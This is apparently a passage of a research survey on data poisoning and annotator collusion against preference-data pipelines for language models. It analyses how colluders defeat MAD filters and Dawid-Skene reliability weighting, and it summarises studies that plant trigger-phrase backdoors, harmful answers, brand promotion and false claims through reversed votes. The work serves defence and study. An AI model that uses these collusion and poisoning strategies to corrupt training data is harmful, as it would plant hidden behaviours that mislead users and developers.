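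With five reports at 75, running the filter a second time makes the result worse. The median of the nine remaining reports is 75, and since five of them equal 75, the MAD is 0. The filter then removes everything that isn't exactly 75, which leaves only the false reports. In general, according to Davies and Gather, if the most common value makes up a share Δ of the data, the MAD's breakdown point falls to ½ − Δ, or to zero if Δ is larger than one half. This happens because an attacker can break a measure of spread by reducing it to zero as well as by inflating it.

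A proposed modification of the MAD widens its interval to allow for repeated values. In the example, the modified MAD is 2 instead of 1, so the filter would keep all eleven reports. This prevents the swamping but also keeps the five false reports.

Annotators voting on a short scale often give the same vote. If three out of five do, the median absolute deviation (MAD) is 0, and a filter based on the MAD removes the other two votes, however close they are to the majority. Three colluders can therefore get both honest votes removed, unless the developer has made an exception for this case.

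### A simulation with benchmark scores

Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation*, simulated an attack on a filter of this type in CoEvalChain, their system for pooling language model test results from many separate evaluators. CoEvalChain uses the median and the MAD to remove outliers. The simulation used benchmark scores rather than preference votes, so it tests the filter's arithmetic but gives no direct evidence about human annotators.

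Researchers took 100 scores for the model InternLM3-8B on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and replaced 10% to 50% of them with the same inflated score. With 10% replaced, the filtered average rose from 71.90 to 72.70, which moved the model ahead of Qwen2.5-7B, whose score they had fixed at 72.46. With 50% replaced, the filter kept all 50 false scores and only ten of the 50 honest ones, so 83.3% of the scores it kept were false.

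The 10% figure isn't a general threshold. The two models were only 0.56 points apart, so a small shift in scores was enough to reverse their order. When Yang and colleagues tested the models centrally instead of through the pooled system, Qwen2.5-7B scored 74.48, and an average of 72.70 would not have overtaken it. The result at 50% is less surprising, since no filter of this kind can be expected to work at the theoretical limit. But the errors were all on one side. The filter threw out 40 honest scores and no false ones, probably because half the scores were identical, which shrank the MAD as in the worked example.

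Yang and colleagues also report that the confidence intervals narrowed as the average moved farther from its uncorrupted value. A developer who judged quality by how narrow the interval was would therefore have trusted the most corrupted result more than any other.

The system's other safeguards don't address this problem directly. Evaluators must commit to a score before seeing anyone else's, which stops them from copying but not from agreeing on a score beforehand. They must also put up a deposit, which makes extra identities more expensive. Payment depends on how close a score is to the median. With the strictest setting that Yang and colleagues allow, this formula would give the five colluders in the worked example about 63% of the reward and the honest evaluator who reported 69 almost nothing.

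### Breakdown functions for rankings

A ranking can't move infinitely far, so a single breakdown point describes it poorly. A few false votes might swap two neighbors, while turning the whole order upside down might take many more. Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis*, therefore use a breakdown function:

ε*(δ) = the smallest share of corruption that can move the consensus ranking by at least δ

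δ is the share of pairs that change order, so 0 means an identical ranking and 1 a complete reversal. The main consensus studied is the Kemeny median, the ranking with the fewest pairs, on average, ordered differently from the voters' rankings.

In one extreme example with four items, corrupting less than 5% of the distribution of rankings could flip more than half of the pairs. The breakdown function depends heavily on the honest voters' preferences. If they nearly all give the same ranking, an attacker needs a large share of the votes. If they are almost indifferent between all the items, a small share can reverse the entire order. If nearly all of them are split between two rankings that differ only in one neighboring pair, a small share can swap that pair, but larger changes still require a large one. Goibert and colleagues compare this to fake reviews, which can lift a product above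 its closest competitors with little effort.

One remedy is to allow ties. An algorithm groups items that the votes barely separate, so an attacker has no fragile order to reverse. In tests on four items, this made the consensus much harder to break when some items were close, with a negligible loss of accuracy. It made no difference when the voters were unanimous or indifferent. If the threshold for a tie is too loose, the algorithm ties every item, which no attacker can break but which contains no information.

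Some filters for preference data discard close comparisons. This removes the comparisons that are easiest for colluders to flip, but it also lets colluders get a clear comparison discarded by making it look close.

In *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip*, Le Caillec, van Elst and colleagues (2026) apply a breakdown function to a finite set of voters and relate it to the margin of victory in elections, the number of changed votes needed to replace the winner. Computing that margin is very hard for some voting rules, and they suspect the full breakdown function is at least as hard to compute in general. A developer may therefore be unable to calculate a ranking method's exact tolerance and have to estimate it by simulation.

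In their simulation, 3,000 voters ranked seven alternatives. Colluders made up between 1% and 45% of the voters, and all of them submitted the true ranking in reverse. Borda, which averages each item's rank, and Copeland, which counts each item's head-to-head wins minus its losses, are two common voting rules. Both withstood substantially more contamination than the theoretical guarantee.

An attacker who only wants to swap two neighboring items under Borda has a more effective ballot than the reversed ranking, which Le Caillec and colleagues describe as the worst case. A reversed ballot puts the lower-ranked item only one place ahead of its rival, while a ballot with that item first and its rival last puts it six places ahead. The simulated tolerance for Borda is therefore probably overstated for small, targeted changes.

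### Five votes at a time

The contamination rates given so far apply to a single set of reports. Preference data consist of thousands of small sets, so a colluder who can choose which set to target needs far fewer votes than the overall rate suggests.

Recall the illustrative pool of 10,000 comparisons with five votes each, in which eight of the 200 annotators are colluders and cast 4% of the votes. If the developer assigns annotators at random, the probability that exactly m colluders judge a given comparison is

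C(8, m) × C(192, 5 − m) / C(200, 5)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b people from a. Multiplying by 10,000 gives about 8,137 comparisons with no colluders, 1,731 with one, 128 with two and four with three or more. Free choice changes the picture completely:

| What the colluders can do | Colluders needed on a comparison | Comparisons under random assignment | Comparisons under free choice |
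|---|---|---|---|
| Win a simple majority | 3 | about 4 | 666 |
| Win if the filter requires four matching votes | 4 | about 0.05 | 500 |
| Win if the filter requires unanimity | 5 | about 0.0002 | 400 |
| Block a comparison if the filter requires unanimity | 1 | up to about 1,860 | up to 2,000 |

Each figure under free choice assumes that the colluders use all their votes for that one aim. The table also counts every vote equally, so fewer colluders might be enough if they managed to raise their own reliability weights.

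An attacker interested in one subject needs even less. If 100 of the comparisons are about a particular medicine, three accounts that judge all of them control the majority every time. That takes 300 votes, or 0.6% of the total. Every label on that medicine could be false even though 99.4% of the votes were honest, a figure that would give a developer no reason to worry. Whether 100 false labels would change the trained model depends partly on how well the training method tolerates them.

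Random assignment is a strong defense because it prevents the colluders from gathering, but they can still do some harm. Suppose honest annotators are each right 80% of the time and err independently, and the colluders always vote for the worse answer. With no colluders, a majority of five would get about 580 of the 10,000 comparisons wrong. With eight colluders assigned at random, it would get about 850 wrong. Nearly all the additional errors would come from comparisons where one or two colluders tipped a vote that honest mistakes had already made close. But these errors would be scattered across the dataset, which would make them much less useful to an attacker with a specific target.

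The protection also weakens quickly as the number of accounts grows, because three colluders have to land on the same comparison by chance:

| Colluding accounts out of 200 | Share of votes | Comparisons with a colluding majority, random assignment |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4% | 4 |
| 20 | 10% | 76 |
| 40 | 20% | 556 |
| 60 | 30% | 1,604 |

Increasing the number of accounts from eight to 40 produces well over a hundred times as many captured comparisons. An attacker needs about 43 randomly assigned accounts to capture as many comparisons as eight accounts with free choice, so random assignment raises the number of accounts needed roughly fivefold in this pool. That would stop a small group, but perhaps not someone who already runs dozens of accounts.

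Some filters fail against fewer than three colluders. NVIDIA's rule for HelpSteer2-Preference keeps the three most similar votes if they span no more than two points. Suppose three honest annotators vote −3, 0 and 1, which on average slightly favors the first answer, and two colluders both vote 3. The three most similar votes are 1, 3 and 3, which span two points, so the rule keeps the comparison with an average of 2.3 in favor of the second answer. The colluders succeed because they agree exactly while the honest annotators do not. If the honest votes had been −2, −2 and −1, the rule would have discarded both colluders' votes.

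### Strict agreement gives each colluder a veto

Requiring unanimity forces colluders to supply all five votes on a comparison to capture it. This reduces the number they can capture from 666 to 400 when annotators choose their own comparisons, and to practically none when comparisons are assigned at random. But it also lets any annotator remove a comparison by disagreeing. If eight colluders each voted on different comparisons, they could block up to 2,000, a fifth of the dataset, with 4% of the votes.

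The actual loss would usually be smaller, because a veto only matters if the other four annotators agree. Five honest annotators who are each right 80% of the time would all agree on only about a third of comparisons. Vetoes do the most damage on easy questions, where honest annotators would nearly always agree and the filter would otherwise keep good labels.

Random assignment barely reduces the number of possible vetoes, from 2,000 to about 1,860, but it spreads them out. A single account with 250 votes and free choice of comparisons could remove all 100 about the medicine in the earlier example. With random assignment, all eight colluders together would see only about 19 of them. They could still dissent on those 19 and vote honestly on everything else, which would make them look like reliable annotators with a few unusual opinions.

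Adding annotators makes it harder for colluders to form a majority but gives them more chances to use a veto. If 19 of the 200 annotators judged each comparison, eight colluders could never form a majority, even if they could choose which comparisons to judge. But if comparisons were assigned randomly, at least one colluder would judge about 56% of them, up from 19% with five annotators per comparison. A single colluder could exploit the vetoes in the rules for HelpSteer3-Preference and possibly HPSv3.

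## How can colluders earn more trust than honest annotators?

Colluders can earn extra trust by voting truthfully on most comparisons and lying together on a few. A filter that weights annotators by estimated reliability may then give each colluder more influence than an honest annotator has. If five annotators judge a comparison with equal votes, it takes three colluders to outvote the others, but two are enough if their votes carry enough extra weight.

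### How agreement turns into weight

The Dawid-Skene method, on which RGPO builds, estimates the true labels and the annotators' accuracy from the same votes. In a simple version with two labels and one accuracy figure per annotator, the estimate for annotator j is

reliability of j = (1/n_j) × Σ P(j's vote is correct)

where the sum runs over j's n_j votes and each probability comes from the current estimate of the true labels. Annotators who agree with the inferred labels gain reliability. That gives their votes more weight, which pulls the inferred labels towards their votes, and the new labels then agree with them more often than the old ones did.

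This loop is useful among honest annotators because the labels that careful people agree on are usually right. But it checks the labels only against the votes. It also relies on annotators making errors independently, which *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) describes as the model's key assumption.

As an illustration, suppose A is the better answer and three honest annotators with an estimated reliability of 0.75 vote for it. Two colluders, whom the method rates at 0.93 because they answer truthfully elsewhere, vote for B. If both answers were equally likely before the votes, the odds in favor of B are

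(0.93/0.07)² × (0.25/0.75)³ = 176.5/27 ≈ 6.5

so the method gives B a probability of about 0.87. A simple majority would have chosen A.

The mistake is squaring the first term. Two people who follow one plan supply one piece of evidence, and counting it once would give odds of 13.3/27 against A, or about a 67% probability that A is better. Some methods try to detect this kind of dependence, but basic Dawid-Skene does not.

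The result depends heavily on the reliabilities. The weight of a vote is log(r/(1 − r)), where r is the annotator's estimated reliability, so for two colluders to beat three honest annotators each of them needs more than one and a half times an honest annotator's weight:

| Reliability of the three honest annotators | Reliability each colluder needs |
|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.72 |
| 0.75 | 0.84 |
| 0.85 | 0.93 |
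| 0.95 | 0.99 |

Colluders therefore gain most from this trick when honest annotators find the questions hard. If honest annotators are at 0.95, colluders would have to look almost perfect to earn more trust.

In the illustrative pool, the eight colluders form a majority on only about four comparisons under random assignment. If two colluders are enough to reverse a result, they could reverse about 132 comparisons, or 1.3% of the dataset.

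Extra weight also helps a colluder who has no partner on a comparison. A lone colluder rated at 0.93 can't overcome four correct honest votes, but if one of the four annotators makes a mistake, the false answer wins with a probability of about 0.60. Under a simple majority, the colluder would need two of them to be wrong.

### What a good reputation costs

Colluders who voted their own honest opinions would probably be no more accurate than anyone else, so a score of 0.93 takes some effort. They could confer and settle each answer by majority vote. If eight people are each right 75% of the time and err independently, their majority vote, with ties broken at random, is right about 93% of the time. One person running eight accounts has only one opinion to draw on, but could ask a strong language model. Colluders who can choose their tasks could also build up a good record on easy comparisons.

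Lying can cost reliability too, unless the lies succeed. In the pool, each colluder casts 250 votes, about 34 of them on comparisons that another colluder also judges. Suppose the colluders can tell which ones these are and lie only there, and that their votes match the inferred label on 201 of the other 216. Suppose also that the developer's algorithm begins by treating every lie as a mistake, and that the three honest annotators on each shared comparison always vote correctly and stay at 0.75. The estimates then develop as follows:

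| Round | Colluder's estimated reliability | Probability given to the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 38% |
| 2 | 0.86 | 57% |
| 3 | 0.88 | 67% |
| 5 | 0.90 | 76% |
| After settling | 0.91 | about 80% |

In the first round, the algorithm gives the colluders' false labels only a 38% chance of being true. That still raises the colluders' estimated reliability enough to make the false labels more likely than the true ones in the second round, and their probability rises further in each later round. These figures only illustrate the mechanism, because a real run would also revise the honest annotators' estimated reliabilities and all the other labels.

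The loop can also work against the colluders. If each of them lies on 60 of 250 votes, with the same accuracy on the rest, the false answers settle at about 35% and lose. The tipping point is about 53 lies, so in this example colluders have to vote truthfully roughly four times in five to win.

Because of this constraint, most of the data the colluders submit is good. Even with 34 lies each, they are right about 80% of the time, compared with 75% for honest annotators. A developer who ranked everyone by true accuracy over all their votes would put the colluders near the top.

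### Experiments with disguised workers

Miao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Attack under Disguise*, tested this strategy against Dawid-Skene on three sets of labels from paid online workers. The workers had judged whether a smile in a photo was genuine, whether two product descriptions referred to the same product, and whether a tweet was positive about a company. They weren't choosing between answers, but each task had two possible labels, as a preference comparison without ties does.

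The researchers simulated malicious workers and chose their votes to maximize the number of items whose inferred label changed plus the malicious workers' estimated reliabilities. They alternated between running Dawid-Skene on all the votes and adjusting the malicious votes to increase this total. The malicious workers ended up agreeing with everyone else on items whose labels they were unlikely to change, and voted falsely only on vulnerable ones.

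Miao and colleagues also simulated workers who voted at random and workers who always contradicted the label inferred from the honest votes. Dawid-Skene gave the random voters reliabilities of around 0.5 and the contrarians very low ones, and neither group achieved much. Always contradicting the honest label can even backfire, because a vote from someone with a reliability below 0.5 counts as evidence for the opposite answer.

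The disguised attack did much better, changing the inferred label on nearly half of the 2,134 smile photos when malicious workers made up 27% of the workforce. When they made up 5%, Dawid-Skene assigned them high reliabilities compared with the honest workers on all three datasets.

Two malicious workers casting 250 votes each changed more than 10% of the smile labels, or over 213 photos. The dataset contains 17,729 honest labels, so their 500 votes were under 3% of the total. They may have changed the labels of some photos they never voted on, because their votes also altered the estimated reliability of everyone else.

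The tweets were much harder to attack, and even the largest group changed the results for only around 2% of them. Each tweet had 20 honest labels, compared with about eight for each photo and three for each pair of products. The share of malicious workers was the same, so the tweets were probably harder to attack because 20 honest votes seldom leave a result close enough to overturn. Most preference datasets have five votes per comparison or fewer, which puts them closer to the more vulnerable photos and product pairs.

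The experiment's main weakness as a guide to real attacks is how much the attacker knew. Miao and colleagues assumed an attacker who could see every honest label and knew the aggregation method, reasoning that someone might intercept the workers' communications. They also tested attackers who knew the honest labels for 30% to 100% of the items and attacked only those. With less knowledge, the attack was weaker but still beat both simple strategies, and the malicious workers kept their high reliabilities. Real colluders might see no honest votes and have to guess which comparisons are close.

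The measure of success is also somewhat generous to the attacker, because it counts any change in the inferred label, even if that label was already wrong. This could matter for the smiles, where untrained workers may often have been wrong to begin with.

Later work reached similar conclusions. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021) describes an optimized attack that increases the error on items the attacker selects, which is closer to what someone interested in a single subject would want. The attack worked with full or partial knowledge. *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning*, by Tahmasebian et al., describes adversaries who answer some tasks reliably to get past the reliability model and lie on the tasks they target.

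### Colluders who never tell the truth on purpose

Colluders can also gain trust without building an honest record, if there are enough of them. Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima (2023), in *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation*, added artificial workers to four real datasets until these workers supplied half of all the labels. The added workers were spammers in one version, who each answered every item at random, and colluders in the other, who all gave the same random answer to each item.

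Dawid-Skene and GLAD, a related method that also estimates each item's difficulty, both handled the spammers well, but they lost a lot of accuracy on all four datasets as the number of colluders grew. On a two-label task, a colluder and a spammer are each right about half the time, so the difference comes from the colluders' agreement with one another, which Dawid-Skene treats as evidence of accuracy.

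Colluders can carry out this attack without knowing the honest votes, but they need far more votes than in the disguised attack. Three of the datasets had ten honest labels per item, so ten colluders had to label every item to supply half of all labels. A developer can also learn little from the experiment about colluders who push a particular false answer, because half of the shared answers on two-label items were correct.

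Ueda and colleagues reduced the damage by dividing each vote's weight by the estimated probability that the worker would answer that item, which shrinks the influence of people who answer many items. In one dataset, where workers judged whether one sentence follows from another, the average honest worker answered about 49 of 800 items, while every colluder answered all 800. Under attack, the correction improved all three aggregation methods, including simple majority voting, but colluders who kept to a normal workload would probably escape most of its effect.

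Without any added workers, the correction helped on the two datasets where the busiest workers tended to be less accurate, but on the other two it made little difference or slightly reduced accuracy. Ueda and colleagues acknowledge that a developer usually can't tell in advance which case applies, because that requires knowing the true labels.

### When poisoned data move the filter

Filters that judge the data instead of the annotators have a similar problem. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, added false training examples to two-way classification datasets. They then used one of five anomaly detectors to remove the 5% of each class that looked most unusual, and trained a linear classifier on the rest.

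The poison amounted to 3% of the clean data. These are the classifiers' error rates on test data:

| Dataset | Task | Clean data | With 3% poison, after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | Spam or ordinary email | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB | Positive or negative review | 12% | 29% |
| Dogfish | Dog or fish | 1% | 8% |
| MNIST-1-7 | Handwritten 1 or 7 | 0.7% | almost unchanged |

The attack placed the false examples in a few tight clusters, which was enough to get past three of the detectors. One removes examples that are far from their five nearest neighbors, but the members of a large enough cluster are one another's neighbors. Another flags examples outside the main directions in which the data vary, but a cluster helps define those directions. The third trains a model on all the data and removes the examples it fits worst. The model is more likely to fit a clustered example than an isolated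 one, because fitting one member of a cluster also fits the others and so reduces the training error more.

The other two detectors measure how far an example lies from the average of its class. A small cluster barely moves that average, so Koh and colleagues instead searched for the most damaging positions within the permitted distance. An older version of one of their attacks, which lacked clustering and two other improvements, never pushed the error on Enron above 10%. This suggests that coordination matters, although the other two improvements could also explain the difference.

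Clustering didn't make the attack less efficient. Koh and colleagues proved that, for a linear classifier of the type they tested and a fixed filter with no gaps or dents in its permitted region, an attacker can achieve any result possible with many different false examples by using copies of just two, one in each class. Removing exact duplicates would do little to stop this, since an attacker can randomly vary each copy a little.

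These results favor the attacker because they assume one who knew the clean data, the test data and the training procedure. The attack also manipulated features such as word counts, so some of the false emails might have looked like nonsense to a person. But Koh and colleagues didn't consider attackers who try to make the filter discard good examples, which could increase the damage.

The detector that removes badly fitted examples closely resembles the reward-gap filter that Yeh and Li tested. Colluders who concentrate false votes on one subject might therefore get the reward model to fit those votes, especially if few honest votes cover that subject. This remains an inference, because Koh and colleagues studied linear classifiers, not preference data.

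*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, an earlier paper by the same researchers (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017), measured what happens when the poison shifts the filter itself. It compared a filter that used the true average of each class with an otherwise identical one that estimated the averages from the poisoned data. With poison equal to 30% of the clean data, the error on MNIST-1-7 stayed at or below 4% with the first filter but reached 40% with the second. On Dogfish, the error stayed at or below 4% with the true averages but was 22% with the estimated ones.

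In a simplified case, a filter keeps everything within a distance R of the average, and an attacker adds a share ε of false examples at a single point. The average shifts towards that point, so the filter now accepts the false examples out to a distance of (1 + ε)R from the original average. At 3% poison, they can lie only 3% farther away than the filter was meant to allow, but at 30% they can lie 30% farther. The attack in the experiment did more than this, because one of the filter's two rules used the line between the two class averages. Moving one average rotated that line, so false examples that had been far outside the permitted region ended up inside it.

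Steinhardt and colleagues certified that both image datasets were resilient to 5% poison or less, even when the filter estimated its averages from the data it was cleaning. The certificate depends on approximations, but it covers every attack of this type, including ones they didn't try. So such a filter isn't necessarily easy to subvert, and much depends on the contamination rate and the dataset.

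A filter can still fail even if the attacker can't move it. On the IMDB reviews, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23% even though the filter used the true averages. The reviews had nearly 90,000 word features, many of them irrelevant to the classification, so an attacker could create false examples that were harmful without being unusual.

For preference data, a committee of reward models that other developers trained is closer to the fixed filter, because colluders in the new dataset can't influence it. A reward model trained on the new votes, or a reliability score estimated from them, is closer to the movable filter.

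### Agreement without a plan

Annotators can make the same mistakes without intending to collude, for example by using the same AI tool. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that companies supplying OpenAI with contractors had dismissed several of them for using AI in their work. Some of the projects involve more than 10,000 contractors, according to an internal document, and one contractor said such dismissals happen all the time. The reporting relies on anonymous contractors and leaked documents, so it establishes that the practice exists but not how common it is.

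The companies do look for AI use. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, told Cox that it removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task. An internal document tells reviewers not to rely on AI-detection software and to judge the overall pattern of someone's work. The signs include repetitive wording, certain punctuation habits and very fast completion. Most of these appear only in written work, such as the summaries and critiques that Cox found contractors writing alongside their ratings. A vote has no wording to examine, so a contractor who asked a chatbot only which answer was better would be harder to catch.

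The arithmetic for annotators who copy a language model is the same as for colluders. Suppose 40 of the 200 annotators copy the votes of one model that is right 93% of the time. Under random assignment, about 2,600 comparisons would each go to at least two of them, and the model would be wrong on about 180 of those. If the method rates the copiers' accuracy at 0.93 and the others' at 0.75, it would choose the model's wrong answer on those 180 even if all the honest annotators voted correctly.

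Copying a model's votes is less dangerous than deliberate poisoning in one respect, because the votes are usually right and nobody chooses where the errors fall. On average, the copiers may even improve the labels. But their errors could cluster on subjects where the model is often wrong, and to the developer the copiers would look like unusually reliable annotators who agree with one another.

Cox also spoke to a contractor who had worked for several AI companies and admitted to sometimes choosing the worst answer on purpose and sometimes choosing at random. This is sabotage, but nothing suggests that the contractor coordinated with others. Reliability weighting works well here because someone who often picks the worst answer will disagree with most other annotators and lose influence. It would be much less effective if the same person coordinated with others and lied only occasionally.

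Shared working conditions might also produce dependent errors. In an untested hypothesis about stress, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that annotators who move between labelling disturbing material and rating chatbot answers could carry strain from one task into the other. People working for the same vendor under the same pressures might then make similar mistakes.

Testing the hypothesis would require records of who judged what, and under which conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that the available preference datasets often include timestamps but don't reliably include annotator identities, and that detailed logs of how tasks reached annotators are often missing. Without those records, an outside researcher would struggle to tell whether annotators were tired, using the same chatbot, or colluding.

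## What have poisoning experiments on preference data found?

Researchers have changed how models behave by falsifying as little as 0.3% of the preference data. Attacks that small relied on a narrow target or a hidden trigger phrase, and one team that used neither had to falsify about a quarter of the data. The experiments mostly used a single label per comparison, so they didn't test filters that compare annotators with each other. Two teams did test filters that compare labels with a trained model, but those filters failed on language-model data.

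### Early attacks

The first attacks differed in what the attacker could change. *On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback for Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced RankPoison, which reverses existing votes without changing the answers. Reversing about 5% of the votes made a model write longer answers, which take more computation to generate. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) let the attacker write the answers too. Poisoned comparisons equal to 1% to 5% of the original dataset were enough to make a model mention a chosen entity favorably or unfavorably.

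### Reversing votes to promote one answer

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, studied an attacker who can only reverse votes and wants a reward model to score one answer above or below the rest. They trained a reward model built on LLaMA-7B with about 30,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset about harmful answers. Reversing 0.3% of the votes, or about 90, made the target answer outscore every other answer, even though they had chosen the one that a clean reward model scored lowest.

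The attacker reversed votes in comparisons where the losing answer resembled the target. Wu and colleagues think this worked so well because the dataset draws on a limited set of prompts and answers, many of them identical. The effect of reversing votes on similar answers therefore carries over to the target.

The 0.3% figure comes from a single training run and isn't a general threshold. In two of three simulated robot tasks, reversing 10% of the votes gave a success rate of only just over 50%. On Amazon product reviews, the best attack had a success rate of 60% to 70% with 1% of the votes and 100% with 5%.

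The poisoned reward model also affected the language model trained with it. The language model picked a randomly chosen target answer less than 1% of the time without an attack, 93% of the time with 1% of votes reversed, and 99% of the time with 5% reversed. The reward model's overall accuracy barely changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

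Wu and colleagues note that 70 annotators produced the full dataset of about 330,000 question-answer pairs, so four of them could poison nearly 6% of it. They recommend using more annotators and taking a majority vote on each comparison, but didn't test either.

Majority voting would probably help a lot if the developer also assigned comparisons to annotators at random. Suppose, for illustration, that five of the 70 annotators judge each of 30,000 comparisons. Four colluders would then form a majority on about 21 of the comparisons (0.07%), whereas the attack used about 90 that the attacker had picked. If the colluders could choose which comparisons to judge, they could form a majority on about 2,850.

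### Attacks on DPO

In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tried to make three models with about 7 billion parameters give harmful answers. They used 42,537 comparisons from Anthropic's data on harmlessness. In the main attack, they reversed votes and added a trigger, a phrase that appears only in poisoned examples, to the prompts. They did this so that the model would learn to misbehave when a user's prompt contains the trigger and to behave normally otherwise.

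They compared poisoning randomly chosen votes with reversing the votes that a model trained on the clean data agreed with most strongly. The table gives GPT-4's ratings, from 1 to 5, of how harmful Llama 2 7B's answers were after five training passes over the data.

| Share of data poisoned | Random choice | Chosen with the clean model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
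| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

Poisoning a carefully chosen 0.5% of the data, about 212 comparisons, did as much damage as poisoning 4% chosen at random. But the effect took several passes to appear. After two passes, the rating was 2.09 with the carefully chosen 0.5% and 1.99 with the random choice.

The attacker also has to know which model the developer is training. The most influential comparisons for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for Mistral or Gemma, though Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5%.

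Without a trigger, the attack required reversing far more votes. Pathmanathan and colleagues had to reverse 25% of the votes, chosen with the clean model, to match the effect of reversing 50% at random. They consider reversing that many impractical. This is an important limit on colluders who only vote, because they can't add a trigger to somebody else's prompt.

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested 22 models with between half a billion and 32 billion parameters. Both of their attacks use a trigger. In the first, a language model edits the winning answer to mention a company, a politician or a political issue, and the edited comparisons make up 3% of the dataset. In the second, the attacker swaps the winning and losing answers in 5% of the dataset to reward answers that are worse in one respect, such as helpfulness or honesty. The researchers favored comparisons between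 answers of similar overall quality, where a reversed vote looks less suspicious.

The results varied widely between models. With the trigger present, the first attack raised mentions of the target by less than 1 percentage point in Yi-1.5-9b and by 82 points in Qwen-1.5-14b, averaged over four targets. Without the trigger, behavior usually changed by less than 2 points. Larger models weren't reliably safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the average effect was 8 points in the smallest model, 78 in the 14-billion-parameter model and 54 in the 32-billion one.

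The second attack cut helpfulness scores by 21 to 58 points, on a scale where Llama-3-8b normally scores about 63. Honesty scores fell by at most 12 points.

Fu and colleagues also varied the share of poisoned data from 0.01% to 5% and fitted a curve in which each additional percentage point multiplies the frequency of the target by a constant. They conclude that even minimal poisoning can have a substantial effect, but their own curve doesn't really support this. For mentions of Tesla by Llama-3-8b, it gives a frequency of about 0.06% with no poison, 0.25% with 1% and 4.5% with 3%, so the first percentage point of poison raises the frequency by only about 0.2 percentage points. The curves are also rough, and the one for mentions of Trump by the same model gives a frequency above 100% at 3% poison.

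A later study, *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), mainly concerns supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, but it also tests DPO. The attack poisoned 10% of the comparisons to make a model volunteer negative views about AI on prompts related to AI. It succeeded more often than before on both models tested, and both still improved on a benchmark built from the same kind of preference data. A developer who chose training data by benchmark scores might therefore have kept the poisoned set.

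The two models learned to rank the poisoned answers higher, but this carried over only partially to the answers they wrote. An experiment that measures only rankings or scores may therefore overstate what users would notice.

### Votes from ordinary users

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel, Andreas and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker much less access. Their attacker is an ordinary chatbot user who writes prompts and clicks thumbs up or down. The user can't write the model's answers, but can get the model to repeat a false claim some of the time and then give those answers a thumbs up.

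They trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 rated answers, 200 of them poisoned, using KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from ratings of single answers instead of comparisons. They then checked whether the model gave a higher probability to a false statement about an invented animal than to a sensible alternative. It did so on 5% of questions before training and on up to 65% afterwards. The figure reached 97% when the attacker could write the answers directly. The model's score on a short version of MMLU, a test of general knowledge, hardly changed.

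Poisoning with false financial news also worked, and adding ordinary votes weakened the effect only a little. With 1,000 poisoned votes and 2,000 ordinary ones, the model preferred the false headline 85% of the time, up from 27%. With 10,000 ordinary votes, it still did so 73% of the time, up from 32%. The additional votes cut the poisoned share of all votes from 33% to 9%, but none of them concerned the same news. The effect seems to depend on the attacker's share of the votes on a subject, as in the earlier example of three accounts that judge every comparison about one medicine.

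In a third test, Hilel and colleagues promoted a security flaw in computer code. With 40% of the ratings poisoned, the model preferred the insecure version 53% of the time, compared with 3% or less before.

A test with two options may exaggerate how often the model would make a false claim unprompted. All the results come from one small model that often treated false headlines as true even before the poisoning. The experiments included no defenses, and Hilel and colleagues acknowledge that companies' own filters may already block such attacks. Limiting the votes from each account would at least force the attacker to open more accounts.

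However, a filter that relies on agreement between users would work poorly. Users rate answers in their own conversations, so each answer may have only one vote.

### Why poisoned comparisons can agree with each other

Colluders who share a target produce votes that support one another, even when each vote concerns a different comparison. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, worked out the effect of one reversed vote on DPO in a simplified setting. They represent each answer x by a fixed list of numerical features, ψ(x), and training adjusts only the weight on each feature. Reversing a vote then changes the gradient of the loss, which determines how training adjusts the weights, by

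β · (ψ(chosen) − ψ(rejected))

where "chosen" and "rejected" refer to the original vote. This change is the same at every stage of training.

The reward-model example from the first section, with scores of 2 and 1, helps to explain why. The losses for the two possible votes differ by 1, exactly the gap between the scores. This holds for any gap z, because

−log σ(−z) − (−log σ(z)) = z

When the features are fixed, the gap is a weighted sum of the feature differences, so its gradient doesn't depend on the current weights.

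The effects of reversed votes add up when the votes all favor the same feature. Suppose each of 100 reversed votes pushes the weight on "mentions brand X" up by one unit and the weight on answer length one unit in a random direction. The pushes on the brand weight total 100 units, while those on length mostly cancel and typically total about 10. A model can then fit all 100 false votes by learning to prefer answers that mention brand X. A filter that assumes errors are scattered would have trouble telling this learned rule from a real preference.

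Such votes can also pass a transitivity check, since always voting for the same answer never creates a cycle by itself.

A trigger phrase removes most of the remaining conflict, because no honest comparison contains it. The model can learn one rule for prompts with the phrase and keep the old rule for all others. Without a trigger, every reversed vote for a harmful answer competes with many honest votes against similar answers. This probably explains much of the difference between the two attacks by Pathmanathan and colleagues, which needed 0.5% of the data with a trigger and 25% without one.

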